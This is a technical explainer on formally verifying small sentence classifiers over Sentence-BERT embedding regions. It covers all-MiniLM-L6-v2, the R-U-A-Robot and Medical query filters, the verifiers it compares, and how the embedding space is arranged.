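# Sentence-BERT embeddings as an input space for robustness verification

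## Sentence encoders, classifiers and robustness certificates

Robustness verification means proving that a neural network gives the same answer to every input in a stated set. Testing can check only a sample of these inputs, while a proof covers all of them, even if there are infinitely many. Most verification techniques were developed for image classifiers, whose inputs are lists of pixel values that can change by any small amount. A sentence can change only by whole characters or words, so there are no intermediate inputs between two neighbouring sentences.

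One line of work avoids this problem by splitting a text classifier in two. A large ready-made network, the encoder, turns each sentence into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A much smaller network, the classifier, assigns the vector to a class. Researchers leave the encoder unchanged, mainly because it is too big for current proof tools, and try to prove properties of the classifier only. The main studies take their encoder from Reimers and Gurevych's *Sentence-BERT* (2019). The fullest account of this approach is *NLP Verification* (2024), by Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, which Cambridge University Press published online as a journal article in April 2025.

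### From a sentence to a vector

Sentence-BERT builds on BERT, a language network that Devlin and colleagues introduced in 2018. A tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token gets a starting vector. BERT then passes these vectors through a stack of transformer layers (12 in the base version, 24 in the large one). In each layer, a weighting mechanism called attention updates each token's vector with information from the other tokens. The vector for "you" therefore differs between "are you a robot" and "can you help me".

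The encoder outputs one vector per token, so longer sentences produce more vectors. Pooling reduces them to one. Reimers and Gurevych tried three pooling methods: keeping only the output for a special token at the start of the input, taking the largest value in each coordinate across the token vectors, and averaging all the token vectors, which is the default.

Pooling alone gives poor sentence vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which equals 1 when they point the same way. Reimers and Gurevych tested how well cosine similarity tracked the labelled similarity of sentence pairs in seven datasets. Averaging BERT's outputs gave a mean rank correlation of 54.81, where 100 is perfect, while using the special-token output gave only 29.19. Averaging GloVe word vectors, an older and much simpler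 method, gave 61.32.

The improvement comes from a second round of training on pairs of sentences. Two copies of BERT with identical weights, called a siamese network, each process one sentence and pool the output into a vector, giving u and v. In the main version, a small extra layer takes u, v and the coordinate-by-coordinate difference |u − v|, and predicts whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Training corrects the shared weights slightly after each wrong prediction. The pairs came from two public collections, SNLI with 570,000 and MultiNLI with 430,000, and one pass through them raised the mean correlation of the base model to 74.89. After training, only the encoder is used.

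Reimers and Gurevych describe two other training objectives. One fits the cosine similarity of u and v to a similarity rating. The other takes an anchor sentence, a similar sentence and a dissimilar sentence, with embeddings a, p and n, and minimises max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 1, 0). This loss is zero only when p is at least one unit closer to a than n is.

None of these objectives uses the classes that a later classifier has to separate. Nearness in the resulting space reflects the kind of similarity in the training pairs, which may not match a category such as "asks whether I am a machine". Reimers and Gurevych designed Sentence-BERT for faster search, not verification. Plain BERT has to process two sentences together to compare them, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million runs and 65 hours. With one vector per sentence, it takes about 5 seconds. Verification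 also needs a vector that depends only on one sentence.

The verification experiments use the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a compact relative of BERT with 22 million parameters. A copy of its model card, Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (mirror)*, lists six layers and an output of 384 coordinates. The model averages its token vectors and rescales the average to length 1. *Pretrained Models*, a page from Sentence Transformers, the library that distributes the model, gives a training set of more than 1 billion pairs, far larger than that of the original Sentence-BERT. The training task was also different. The network received one sentence of a pair and had to pick out its true partner from among randomly sampled sentences, according to DeepInfra's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* page.

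The model also cuts off its input after 256 tokens, although the underlying architecture could take 512. Tom Aarsen, who maintains the library, confirmed this limit in a Hugging Face discussion. Two long texts that differ only after the first 256 tokens get the same vector, but this matters little for one-line questions.

### What a certificate claims

The encoder E maps a sentence s to a vector E(s) in the embedding space, and the classifier N maps that vector to one score per class, N(E(s)). The system predicts the class with the highest score. The full system is the composition N∘E, which applies E first and then N.

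In practice, another step comes between the two networks. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the software behind the experiments, shortens the 384-coordinate vectors by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most and keeps only the coordinates along them. Having fewer coordinates makes training and verification faster and the verifier's approximations tighter. In the baseline experiments of the 2024 study, the classifier takes 30 numbers as input. It is simplest to count this fixed reduction as part of E, so that the proofs concern regions of a 30-dimensional space.

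A region here is any set of vectors over which we want a guarantee. The most common kind is a box, which sets a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate. A robustness certificate for a region S and a class c is a proof that N assigns class c to every point in S. With two classes, let f(x) be the score of class c minus the score of the other class. The certificate is then a proof that f(x) > 0 for every x in S.

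A certificate shows that the classifier assigns class c to every point in a region, though almost none of those points is the embedding of a sentence. Researchers have to judge separately whether c is the correct class, normally from the labels of the sentences around which they drew the region.

### How verifiers find proofs

A verifier is a program that looks for such a proof. It is sound if it never returns a proof of a false claim. A complete verifier, given enough time, always finds either a proof or a counterexample, which is a point in the region that the classifier assigns to the other class. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown", in which case the claim may be false, or it may be true but the verifier's approximations are too coarse to prove it. Randomised smoothing, a separate family of methods, adds random noise to inputs and gives guarantees that hold only with high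 probability. Casadio and colleagues use only deterministic verifiers instead.

Verification is difficult because the classifier's hidden units apply the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Each unit is either off (output 0) or on (output z), and the network is a linear function within any fixed pattern of off and on units. But 128 units have 2¹²⁸ conceivable patterns, too many to check one by one, so verifiers work with bounds on each unit's output instead.

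A small example shows how much depends on the kind of bound. Take a region with two coordinates, x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, and the score

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The aim is to prove that f is positive everywhere in the region. Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.5, 0.9] and the difference x₁ − x₂ in [0.1, 0.5]. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives [0.5 − 0.5, 0.9 − 0.1] = [0, 0.8]. The lower end is 0, which is not positive, so the proof fails.

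The claim is true all the same. To reach 0, the sum would have to be 0.5, which needs x₁ = 0.4, while the difference would have to be 0.5, which needs x₁ = 0.6. No point does both. Interval arithmetic has lost the fact that the same x₁ appears in both terms. A method that keeps the variables as symbols gets

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂,

which is at least 0.2, and the proof goes through.

If x₂ can now go up to 0.5, the difference x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.1 to 0.5, so the second unit is on in part of the region and off in the rest, and f is no longer a single linear function. One way to bound f is to replace ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it over this range, which gives a lower bound of about 0.17. The true minimum is 0.2, so the bound is slightly low, but it is positive and therefore enough. Another way is to split the region in two. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the score is 2x₂, which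 is at least 0.2. Where x₁ < x₂, the second term vanishes and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.5. Splitting gives the exact minimum but requires solving two problems instead of one, and in a real network the number of cases can double with each further split.

The four verifiers in the study by Casadio and colleagues differ mainly in how they trade these options against each other:

- ERAN works by abstract interpretation, which means that it pushes an over-sized but simple description of the region through the network layer by layer. It uses straight-line bounds like the one above, including bounds that cover several units jointly. In this study it serves as an incomplete verifier.
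- CORA belongs to the same family and is also incomplete here. It accepts zonotopes, which are boxes generalised to allow slanted sides, as well as ordinary boxes.
- Marabou is complete. It writes the network and the negation of the claim as a system of constraints and searches for a solution, with an extension of the simplex algorithm that handles ReLU units. A solution is a counterexample, and if none exists the claim holds.
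- αβ-CROWN combines fast straight-line bounds with systematic splitting, a scheme known as branch and bound, and runs on graphics processors. Casadio and colleagues treat it as complete. It was the best performer in the 2024 round of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers.

### The two datasets and the baseline classifier

Both datasets in the study represent the task of a filter in front of a chatbot. The filter has to catch one critical kind of query so that the larger system can handle it safely.

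The first is R-U-A-Robot, a set of 6,800 English queries built around the question "Are you a robot?". Proposed legislation would require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks. Disclosure is the right response to 2,720 of the queries, and 3,400 are about something else. The remaining 680 are ambiguous, and Casadio and colleagues count them as positive as a precaution, which gives two classes of 3,400. The positive class includes many wordings of nearly the same question.

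The Medical dataset has 2,917 queries, of which 1,417 are medical and 1,500 are not. Its compilers took questions from Reddit forums such as r/AskDocs, and annotators graded the medical ones by risk. The two higher risk grades were rare, so Casadio and colleagues merged all the grades into one class. The task is to recognise a medical query so that the chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. These queries vary much more in meaning than the robot questions do.

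In both datasets, the negative class is everything outside the positive class and has no common meaning, so the study draws its regions only around positive sentences (3,400 for R-U-A-Robot and 989 for Medical). Casadio and colleagues describe these as training sentences, but 3,400 is the size of the whole positive class in R-U-A-Robot, which would leave no positive sentences for the test set.

The baseline classifier takes the 30 numbers, passes them to a layer of 128 units and ends in a layer of 2, one for each class. It has roughly 4,200 adjustable parameters, about a five-thousandth as many as the encoder. Casadio and colleagues trained it five times on each dataset using standard stochastic gradient descent on a cross-entropy loss, without trying to make it robust. Mean accuracy on test sentences was 93.57% for R-U-A-Robot and 94.49% for Medical.

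All four verifiers ran on one task, with a network of the same shape trained to resist worst-case changes to its input. The regions were boxes around medical queries and machine-generated variants of them. Verifiability is the share of regions that a verifier proves.

| Verifier | Complete | Boxes proved |
|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | yes | 88.41% |
| Marabou | yes | 82.24% |
| ERAN | no | 57.36% |
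| CORA | no | 29.10% |

If the tools are sound, the classifier gives one class throughout at least 88% of these boxes. ERAN's shortfall of 31 points against αβ-CROWN is then due to coarse approximation, not the classifier. The two complete verifiers also differ, although they should agree given unlimited time. Marabou presumably ran out of time on some boxes. Casadio and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that Marabou's precision gives it higher verifiability than αβ-CROWN, but their own figures show the opposite. A low verifiability score can therefore reflect the verifier as much as the network, and percentages from different tools are not directly comparable.

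## Why verification is done on sentence vectors rather than on text

Ideally, a proof would cover the encoder and the classifier together, all the way from text to class. Casadio and colleagues say so in the ANTONIO paper, but conclude that current tools can handle only the classifier. The case for working with sentence vectors rests on four premises:

1. Verifiers need inputs that vary continuously within known bounds, and text does not.
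2. Transformers such as BERT are too large to verify whole.
3. Every sentence vector has the same length, so one region can hold rewordings with different numbers and orders of words.
4. Sentences with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together, so the region can be small.

### Bounded, continuous inputs

In the annual verification competition, a tool receives a network and a specification that sets bounds on the input numbers and describes the outputs that count as failures. Images fit this format easily, but words do not, because there are no intermediate values between words such as "robot" and "person".

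A proof about discrete text is still possible. A small set of sentences needs no verifier, since running the classifier on every one is a complete check. If "Are you a robot?" has two allowed spellings of "you" and four allowed nouns, there are only eight sentences to run. But the number grows exponentially with sentence length. With five options for each word, a 20-word sentence has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion.

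Verifiers can also handle yes-or-no inputs encoded as numbers. The SAT ReLU benchmark does this with random logic formulas of up to 100 variables. Each true-or-false variable becomes a number between 0 and 1. Half of the network evaluates the formula, and the other half rejects any value that is neither 0 nor 1. Four tools solved all 100 problems in the latest competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

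Verifiers need numbers with bounds, but those numbers can represent discrete choices. Text networks also turn words into vectors at their first step, so a continuous space is available there too. The need for continuous inputs therefore explains why researchers use vectors, but not why they use sentence vectors rather than word vectors.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Verification is done on sentence vectors mainly because of the encoder's size. In 2023, Casadio and colleagues contrasted the 110 million parameters of BERT's base version with αβ-CROWN's capacity, which they put at a few hundred thousand nodes. This comparison makes the gap look larger than it is, because a network usually has many more parameters (adjustable numbers) than nodes (units such as a single ReLU). The baseline classifier, for instance, has 128 ReLU units but about 4,200 parameters.

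Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty. The table shows how αβ-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, did on five of the benchmarks. A problem counts as settled if the tool found a proof or a valid counterexample within the time limit.

| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Two-layer sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
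| ViT | Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| cGAN | Image generators with a checking network | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGGNet-16 | Convolutional image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

αβ-CROWN proved all 18 of VGGNet-16's properties, although the network has more parameters than BERT. Some of these properties let a single pixel vary, and others let every pixel vary. If the allowed change is small enough, most ReLU units stay on or off throughout, so the verifier has few cases to split. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers can vary.

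The vision transformers are the networks in the table most similar to BERT. They have roughly one two-thousandth of VGGNet-16's parameters, yet αβ-CROWN settled only 61.5% of their problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team that proposed the benchmark had already cut these networks down to two or three layers with three attention heads each, because transformers are so hard to verify.

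The team also replaced layer normalisation, which BERT uses, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides each vector by a quantity that depends on the vector itself. Batch normalisation uses constants after training, so it is a linear step that is easy to bound.

The 61.5% applies only to the harder problems, because the team had removed images for which an attack found a counterexample and images that a simple bounding method could verify. The remaining 38.5% is therefore not the share of all such problems that are out of reach. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, but the benchmark has too few counterexamples left to reliably reveal false proofs, and Ladner and colleagues recorded ten incorrect results from ACT on other benchmarks. The figure from αβ-CROWN is therefore safer to use.

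Attention is hard to verify because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Suppose an attention step averages two tokens with weights w and 1 − w, and both tokens have the value 1. The result is always w + (1 − w) = 1. If w can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, so can 1 − w. Interval arithmetic ignores the relation between the two weights and adds their minimums and their maximums separately, which gives a range of 0.6 to 1.4. Better methods track some of these relations but not all of them, and the next layer starts from the inflated range. In a real transformer, the weights come from exponentials and divisions, and the token values also vary.

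The encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is much smaller than BERT, but it still has six layers and around 300 times as many parameters as the competition's transformers. A 2026 paper by the developers of NeuralSAT, another verifier in the competition, presents an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models. The competition results nevertheless support the decision to leave the encoder out. The main obstacles are attention, depth and the number of inputs that vary, more than the parameter count that the original argument relied on.

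The small sentence classifier does not present this difficulty. The safeNLP benchmark, which Casadio and three colleagues built from the two datasets described above, allows 20 seconds per problem. Two tools solved every problem, although most of the answers were counterexamples.

### Rewordings that change length or order

The size of the encoder could also be a reason to use a smaller text network and verify all of it. Several groups have done this with networks that take one vector per word, but the number of inputs then depends on the number of words. If each word vector has d coordinates, a four-word sentence is a point in 4d dimensions and a five-word sentence is a point in 5d dimensions, so no single box can contain both.

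Pooling removes this problem by giving every sentence a vector of the same size. "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" differ in length and share only the word "a", but after encoding and dimensionality reduction each is a list of 30 numbers, so one box can contain both points.

ANTONIO uses this freedom when it generates variants. At word level, it can delete "me" from "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", repeat a word, or swap two neighbouring words to get "if you are chatbot a?". At character level, it inserts, deletes, swaps or repeats letters, or replaces one with its neighbour on the keyboard, as in "Are you a ronot?". These character-level edits apply only to words of three or more letters and leave the first and last letters unchanged. Even a one-letter typo can change the length of a transformer's input, because the tokenizer may split an unfamiliar word into more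 pieces.

Because sentence vectors all have the same length, one region can cover different rewordings, but a particular rewording may still fall outside it. Readers can tell whether a proof over a list of allowed word substitutions covers a given sentence, but they have to run the encoder to find out whether a box of vectors contains it. Casadio and colleagues point out that the encoder has no inverse, which makes it hard for people to understand which sentences a region captures.

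Word-level methods are also less restricted than the argument suggests. Welbl and colleagues, for example, published work in 2020 on verified robustness to word deletion. The advantage of sentence vectors is that one kind of region can cover typos, deletions, reordering and complete paraphrases, without a new proof method for each.

Verifying on sentence vectors is useful only if similar sentences have vectors that are close together. The encoder's training encourages this but doesn't guarantee it. If the vectors for rewordings of a question are far apart, a box around them will be large, which makes it harder to verify and more likely to include vectors of sentences with different meanings.

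### What each method would prove about "Are you a robot?"

The alternatives differ in what they certify and in the size of network they can handle. The table shows each method applied to the same question, where the positive class means the user is asking whether the chatbot is human.

| Method | What it would prove | What the proof covers | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds over word substitutions | Every sentence made by swapping words for listed alternatives, such as "Are you a machine?", gets the positive class | The whole of a small text network | Deterministic |
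| ε-balls on word vectors | The class stays positive if the word vectors of this sentence move by up to ε | The whole of a small transformer | Deterministic |
| Randomised smoothing | A majority vote over randomly altered copies of the sentence stays positive under the listed substitutions | A voting version of a model of any size | Probabilistic |
| Boxes of sentence vectors | Every vector in a box around this question and its variants gets the positive class | The classifier only | Deterministic |

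Two 2019 studies, by Jia et al. and Huang et al., used interval bounds over word substitutions. For each position in the sentence, the method finds the smallest box containing the vectors of all the allowed words, then passes these boxes through the network with interval arithmetic. One pass can cover trillions of sentences, and the result applies to actual text. But the bounds are loose, so the networks have to be small and need special training to keep the intervals narrow. According to the survey in the ANTONIO paper (Casadio et al.), both studies used GloVe word vectors and networks of two to four layers.

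Shi and colleagues verified transformers themselves in 2020. Their regions are ε-balls, which contain every point within a distance ε of a given vector. The proof covers attention, but only for small shifts in word vectors. A proof for "Are you a robot?" therefore applies to "Are you a machine?" only if the vector for "machine" lies within ε of the vector for "robot". Their transformers had at most three layers, and they considered BERT too challenging, as Casadio and colleagues report. Bonaert and colleagues returned to certifying transformers in 2021.

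Randomised smoothing is the most serious challenge to the argument from size, because it needs only the model's outputs and so works with a transformer of any size. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a sentence and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, a statistical bound shows that no allowed substitution could change the result. Ye and colleagues used it for synonym substitutions.

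The certificate then applies to the voting system, which has to run the model many times for each query. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, typically 0.01% according to Casadio and colleagues. At that rate, 3,400 certificates would include about 0.3 false ones on average. This risk is small compared with the benefit of including the encoder in the guarantee. Deterministic tools also make errors. Even αβ-CROWN, which solved more than 3,000 problems in the main track of the 2026 competition, gave one incorrect result there, although this was on a benchmark designed to catch such errors.

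The encoder's size alone therefore does not justify leaving it out of the verification. The choice also depends on wanting a deterministic proof and wanting to cover more than synonym substitution. Casadio and colleagues object to the smoothing work mainly because it handles only one kind of change.

Another, more practical reason to use sentence vectors is that the region can be defined separately from the proof algorithm. In the interval-bound studies, the region's definition is part of the algorithm, so changing one means changing the other. ANTONIO constructs the boxes and writes them and the classifier in the competition's standard file formats, so any verifier that reads those formats can do the proof. Researchers can then compare different regions with one verifier, compare different verifiers on the same regions, and switch to a better verifier when one becomes available.

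### A verified filter in front of a chatbot

A certificate for such a small network is useful only if the network has its own function in the system. Here, it filters queries before they reach the chatbot. If the classifier recognises a question about whether the chatbot is human, the system can send a prewritten disclosure, so nobody has to verify what the large model would have said. All other queries go to the chatbot, and the certificate does not cover its answers.

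This design makes sense when a false alarm costs less than a miss. If the filter wrongly flags a question about the weather, the user gets an unnecessary reminder that they are talking to a machine. If it misses a real question about identity, the user may be deceived and the developer may face legal consequences. Suppose that a miss costs M, a false alarm costs F, and p is the probability that the query really is about identity. Letting the query through has an expected cost of pM, while flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Flagging is cheaper when

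p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should flag any query with more than a 1% chance of being about identity. The balance may differ for medical queries, because a chatbot that keeps refusing harmless questions soon becomes useless.

Each certificate shows that the classifier never assigns the negative class within a region around positive sentences. This rules out misses in that region but does not limit false alarms. A classifier that flagged every query would pass every check and still be worthless as a filter, so verifiability means little unless accuracy on ordinary queries is reported with it.

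The drawback of this approach is that it relies on the encoder E without verifying it. A certificate for N covers a new wording s only if E(s) lies in the verified region, and the proof does not guarantee that it will.

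## How Sentence-BERT vectors are arranged in space

Casadio and colleagues use "locality" to mean the assumption that the encoder maps similar sentences to nearby points and dissimilar sentences to distant ones. If the vector for "Do you like robots?" lies close to the vector for "Are you a robot?", a region around the second vector may include the first, even though the two questions belong to different classes.

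Encoders differ in how far apart they place sentences, so the same distance can separate a question from its rewording in one embedding space and two unrelated sentences in another.

### Length, angle and distance

Because all-MiniLM-L6-v2 rescales its output to length 1, every sentence vector lies on the surface of a sphere in 384 dimensions. Two sentence vectors can therefore differ only in direction.

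On this sphere, cosine similarity and ordinary distance carry the same information. For two vectors u and v of length 1, the cosine is simply u·v, so

‖u − v‖² = u·u − 2u·v + v·v = 2 − 2cos(u, v).

| Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | 2 |

Near the top of the table, distance grows quickly as cosine similarity falls from 1. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.96 are already 0.28 apart, about a seventh of the sphere's diameter.

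Casadio and colleagues give the range of cosine similarity as 0 to 1, but it runs from −1 to 1. The error matters little, because they use the measure only to check whether a variant's similarity to its original is above 0.6. But negative values occur, and with this encoder they should be common among unrelated sentences.

Because each vector has length 1, the squares of its 384 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√384, or 0.05. Casadio and colleagues use ε-cubes with ε = 0.05 in some experiments. In the full space, such a cube would let every coordinate change by about its typical size, and the cube's corners would lie 0.98 from its centre. Nearly all of its points would also lie off the sphere, so the encoder could not map any sentence to them.

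A high cosine does not guarantee similar meaning. Steck and colleagues argued in 2024 that cosines can be arbitrary in some linear models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) cites this argument and compares cosine with 18 other simple measures on 19 encoders. For encoders whose vectors are well spread, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the best alternative improved the rank correlation with labelled similarity by only 0.001 on average. Cosine is therefore a reasonable choice here, but it is still a rough guide to meaning, since the average correlation was only 0.602.

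### How far apart unrelated sentences lie

Vectors from many language models cluster in a few directions instead of spreading evenly, a property known as anisotropy. A common measure is the mean cosine between random pairs. For vectors of length 1, this equals the squared length of the average vector, which is close to zero when the vectors point equally in all directions and cancel out, and nearly 1 when they all point roughly the same way.

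Mu and Viswanath found in 2018 that word vectors share a dominant mean direction and a few strong directions of variation. According to the summary in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), these directions reflect a word's frequency more than its meaning. Ethayarajh found in 2019 that vectors from BERT and GPT-2 lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have high cosine similarity. This may help explain why averaged BERT outputs did worse than simple GloVe vectors in the Sentence-BERT tests.

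Researchers then tried to spread the vectors out. BERT-flow (2020) learns a transformation that distributes them more evenly. Whitening uses a linear transformation to equalise their variance in all directions. Gao and colleagues showed in 2021 that contrastive training, which pulls matching sentences together and pushes others apart, also spreads the vectors.

In 2020, Wang and Isola proposed two measures of what contrastive training should achieve. Alignment is the mean squared distance between the vectors of matching pairs. Uniformity is the logarithm of the mean of exp(−2‖u − v‖²) over random pairs. Lower is better for both. Uniformity is needed because an encoder that gave every sentence the same vector would have perfect alignment. The training task of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 rewards both properties, since the network has to pick a sentence's true partner from random ones.

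The table gives Parupudi's measurements for five of the encoders, computed on sentences from seven public datasets. BGE-large and E5-large are newer sentence encoders, while BERT and GPT-2 are plain language models whose token vectors are averaged to represent a sentence. The distances are calculated from the cosines with the formula above.

| Encoder | Mean cosine of random pairs | Corresponding distance | Coordinates | Effective dimension |
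|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.018 | 1.40 | 384 | 142 |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 1.18 | 1,024 | 128 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.78 | 1,024 | 122 |
| BERT-base | 0.549 | 0.95 | 768 | 50 |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.09 | 768 | 2 |

The effective dimension in the last column is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. It equals the number of coordinates if the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 if all the variance is along a single direction. Parupudi reports it as a fraction of the number of coordinates, 0.371 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

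By these measures, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has a favourable geometry. Unrelated sentences lie almost at right angles, at a distance of 1.40. The effective dimension of 142 implies that cosines between random pairs have a standard deviation of about 1/√142, or 0.08, so a cosine of 0.6 is roughly seven standard deviations above the mean for unrelated sentences. With GPT-2, unrelated sentences would be only 0.09 apart, and a region would have to be tiny to exclude them.

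E5-large has a high mean cosine for another reason. Its vectors share a large offset but vary in many directions around it, and Parupudi counts the encoder as well spread. A shared offset is easy to handle because a box can be placed anywhere in the space. Variance concentrated in a few directions is more serious because it leaves little room to separate one meaning from another. GPT-2 has 41% of its variance in a single coordinate, compared with 0.4% for all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

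These figures describe general English text. The positive sentences in R-U-A-Robot are mostly different wordings of one question, so their vectors should lie much closer together and vary in fewer directions than those of general text. An identity question and an innocent question about robots may still be close together, even if random sentences are far apart.

For locality, the gap between matching and non-matching sentences matters more than either distance alone. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) measures this gap for eight encoders of ancient languages, using verses of the Latin Bible and sentences from the treatise *De Trinitate*. It subtracts the mean cosine of random pairs from that of matching pairs and divides the result by the standard deviation of the random pairs. The gap's rank correlation with the encoders' success at finding the right match was 0.90,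 compared with −0.62 for anisotropy. According to the study, eight encoders are too few for these coefficients to be more than descriptive.

### What the reduction to 30 coordinates keeps

Principal component analysis finds directions at right angles to each other and discards the 354 along which the data vary least. The classifier receives only the remaining 30 coordinates.

As a result, the squared distance between two vectors splits into two parts:

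(full distance)² = (distance in the 30 kept directions)² + (distance in the discarded directions)².

The reduction can bring two sentence vectors closer together but never move them further apart. This makes it easier for a region to contain all the rewordings of a question, but also for a sentence of the wrong class to fall inside it. The reduced vectors no longer have length 1, so the link between cosine similarity and distance holds only for the original vectors.

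Parupudi's effective dimension of 142 for general text means that the squares of each direction's share of the variance add up to 1/142. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any 30 directions together therefore hold at most √(30/142), or 46%, of the variance. For R-U-A-Robot or Medical, 30 directions probably hold a larger share, because the sentences cover a narrower range of subjects and the directions can be fitted to them.

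Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance and ignores the class labels, so it could keep a direction that mainly reflects a query's length or tone and drop a lower-variance direction that separates the classes. The baseline classifier still reaches about 94% test accuracy on both datasets, so enough information remains for the classification task itself.

*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) tests much longer vectors from newer encoders, and its results make that accuracy unsurprising. Classification and clustering performance fell very little even when less than 0.5% of the coordinates were kept, which would be about 20 out of 4,000. But the vectors for these tasks had a lower intrinsic dimension than those for search and for rating similarity. A reduction that is safe for classification may therefore lose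 some of the finer differences in meaning that determine which sentences are neighbours.

Parupudi's removal experiment suggests the same. Deleting the ten strongest directions from well-spread encoders lowered the average correlation between cosine similarity and labelled similarity by only 0.014. These directions carry some information about meaning, but most of it must lie in the other directions. In encoders with crowded vectors, deleting the ten strongest directions raised the correlation from 0.324 to 0.417, which suggests that they were mostly noise. Principal component analysis keeps the strongest directions, so it suits all-MiniLM-L6-v2 better than GPT-2.

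The reduction also brings the corners of an ε-cube closer to its centre. With 30 coordinates and ε = 0.05, they lie √30 × 0.05, or 0.27, from the centre, instead of 0.98 before the reduction. The whole dataset occupies a much larger region. Casadio and colleagues report a volume of 6.14 × 10⁻⁵ for the box around all the R-U-A-Robot training sentences. A cube with this volume would have sides of 0.72, compared with 0.1 for the ε-cube. For the Medical dataset, the sides would be 0.69.

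A cosine threshold of 0.6 allows distances of up to 0.89 in the full space, but a variant is certain to fall inside the ε-cube around its original only if that distance is at most 0.05, which requires a cosine of nearly 0.999. It is certain to fall outside if the distance in the 30 kept coordinates is more than 0.27. Otherwise, whether it falls inside depends on the direction in which it differs from the original, so the region's shape matters as well as its size.

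Another weakness of cubes is that they are based on Chebyshev distance, the largest difference between two points in any one coordinate. A point lies inside an ε-cube if its Chebyshev distance from the centre is at most ε. This distance ignores the differences in all other coordinates, and Parupudi found that it tracks labelled similarity less well than cosine does, with a correlation 0.042 lower on average for well-spread encoders. Parupudi measured this in the encoders' original coordinates, so the gap could be larger or smaller after the reduction.

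### Typing errors and rewordings

Casadio and colleagues test locality by generating variants of each sentence and counting how many have a cosine similarity to the original above 0.6. ANTONIO introduces typing errors and word edits, and Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, rewords the sentences. The table shows the share of variants above the threshold when all-MiniLM-L6-v2 produces the embeddings.

| Original sentences | Typing errors | Word edits | Vicuna rewordings |
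|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot, positive | 87.84% | 99.24% | 67.00% |
| R-U-A-Robot, negative | 78.12% | 12.52% | 58.84% |
| Medical, positive | 96.12% | 99.56% | 92.07% |
| Medical, negative | 95.76% | 99.35% | 83.29% |

For positive R-U-A-Robot sentences, the counts are 14,450 typing errors, 17,340 word edits and 12,223 rewordings. The first two numbers are exactly five and six times 2,890, which is 85% of the 3,400 sentences in the class. This suggests that the experiment set some positive sentences aside for testing.

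Typing errors cause more trouble than word edits. A reader can understand "Are you a ronot?", but the encoder's tokenizer may split "ronot" into unfamiliar pieces, so that the sentence loses its most important word. By contrast, deleting "me" from "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" keeps every important word. Typing errors cause less trouble in the Medical dataset, perhaps because its queries contain more words that identify the subject.

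These movements affect the classifier's results. The baseline classifier recognised 91.29% of the positive sentences in the original R-U-A-Robot test set, but only 71.86% in a test set of variants. The drop was smaller for Medical, from 93.25% to 89.64%. Some apparent misses on R-U-A-Robot may be correct, because a reworded sentence may no longer ask about the chatbot's identity.

The low pass rate for Vicuna's rewordings is ambiguous in the same way. Casadio and colleagues use it to judge the encoder, but they also use the threshold to remove bad rewordings. The 33% that fail could mean that the encoder places many similar sentences too far apart, or that Vicuna often changed the meaning. Both probably contribute, since human raters found that some rewordings had changed class.

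Pass rates from different encoders are also hard to compare. Casadio and colleagues repeated the count with two larger S-GPT encoders, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. For positive R-U-A-Robot sentences, about 98% of the typing errors passed, as did 79% and 82% of the rewordings. These encoders may handle typing errors better, but they may also give higher cosines to all pairs. With E5 encoders, even clearly dissimilar sentences have cosines between 0.6 and 1, so a threshold of 0.6 would remove almost nothing.

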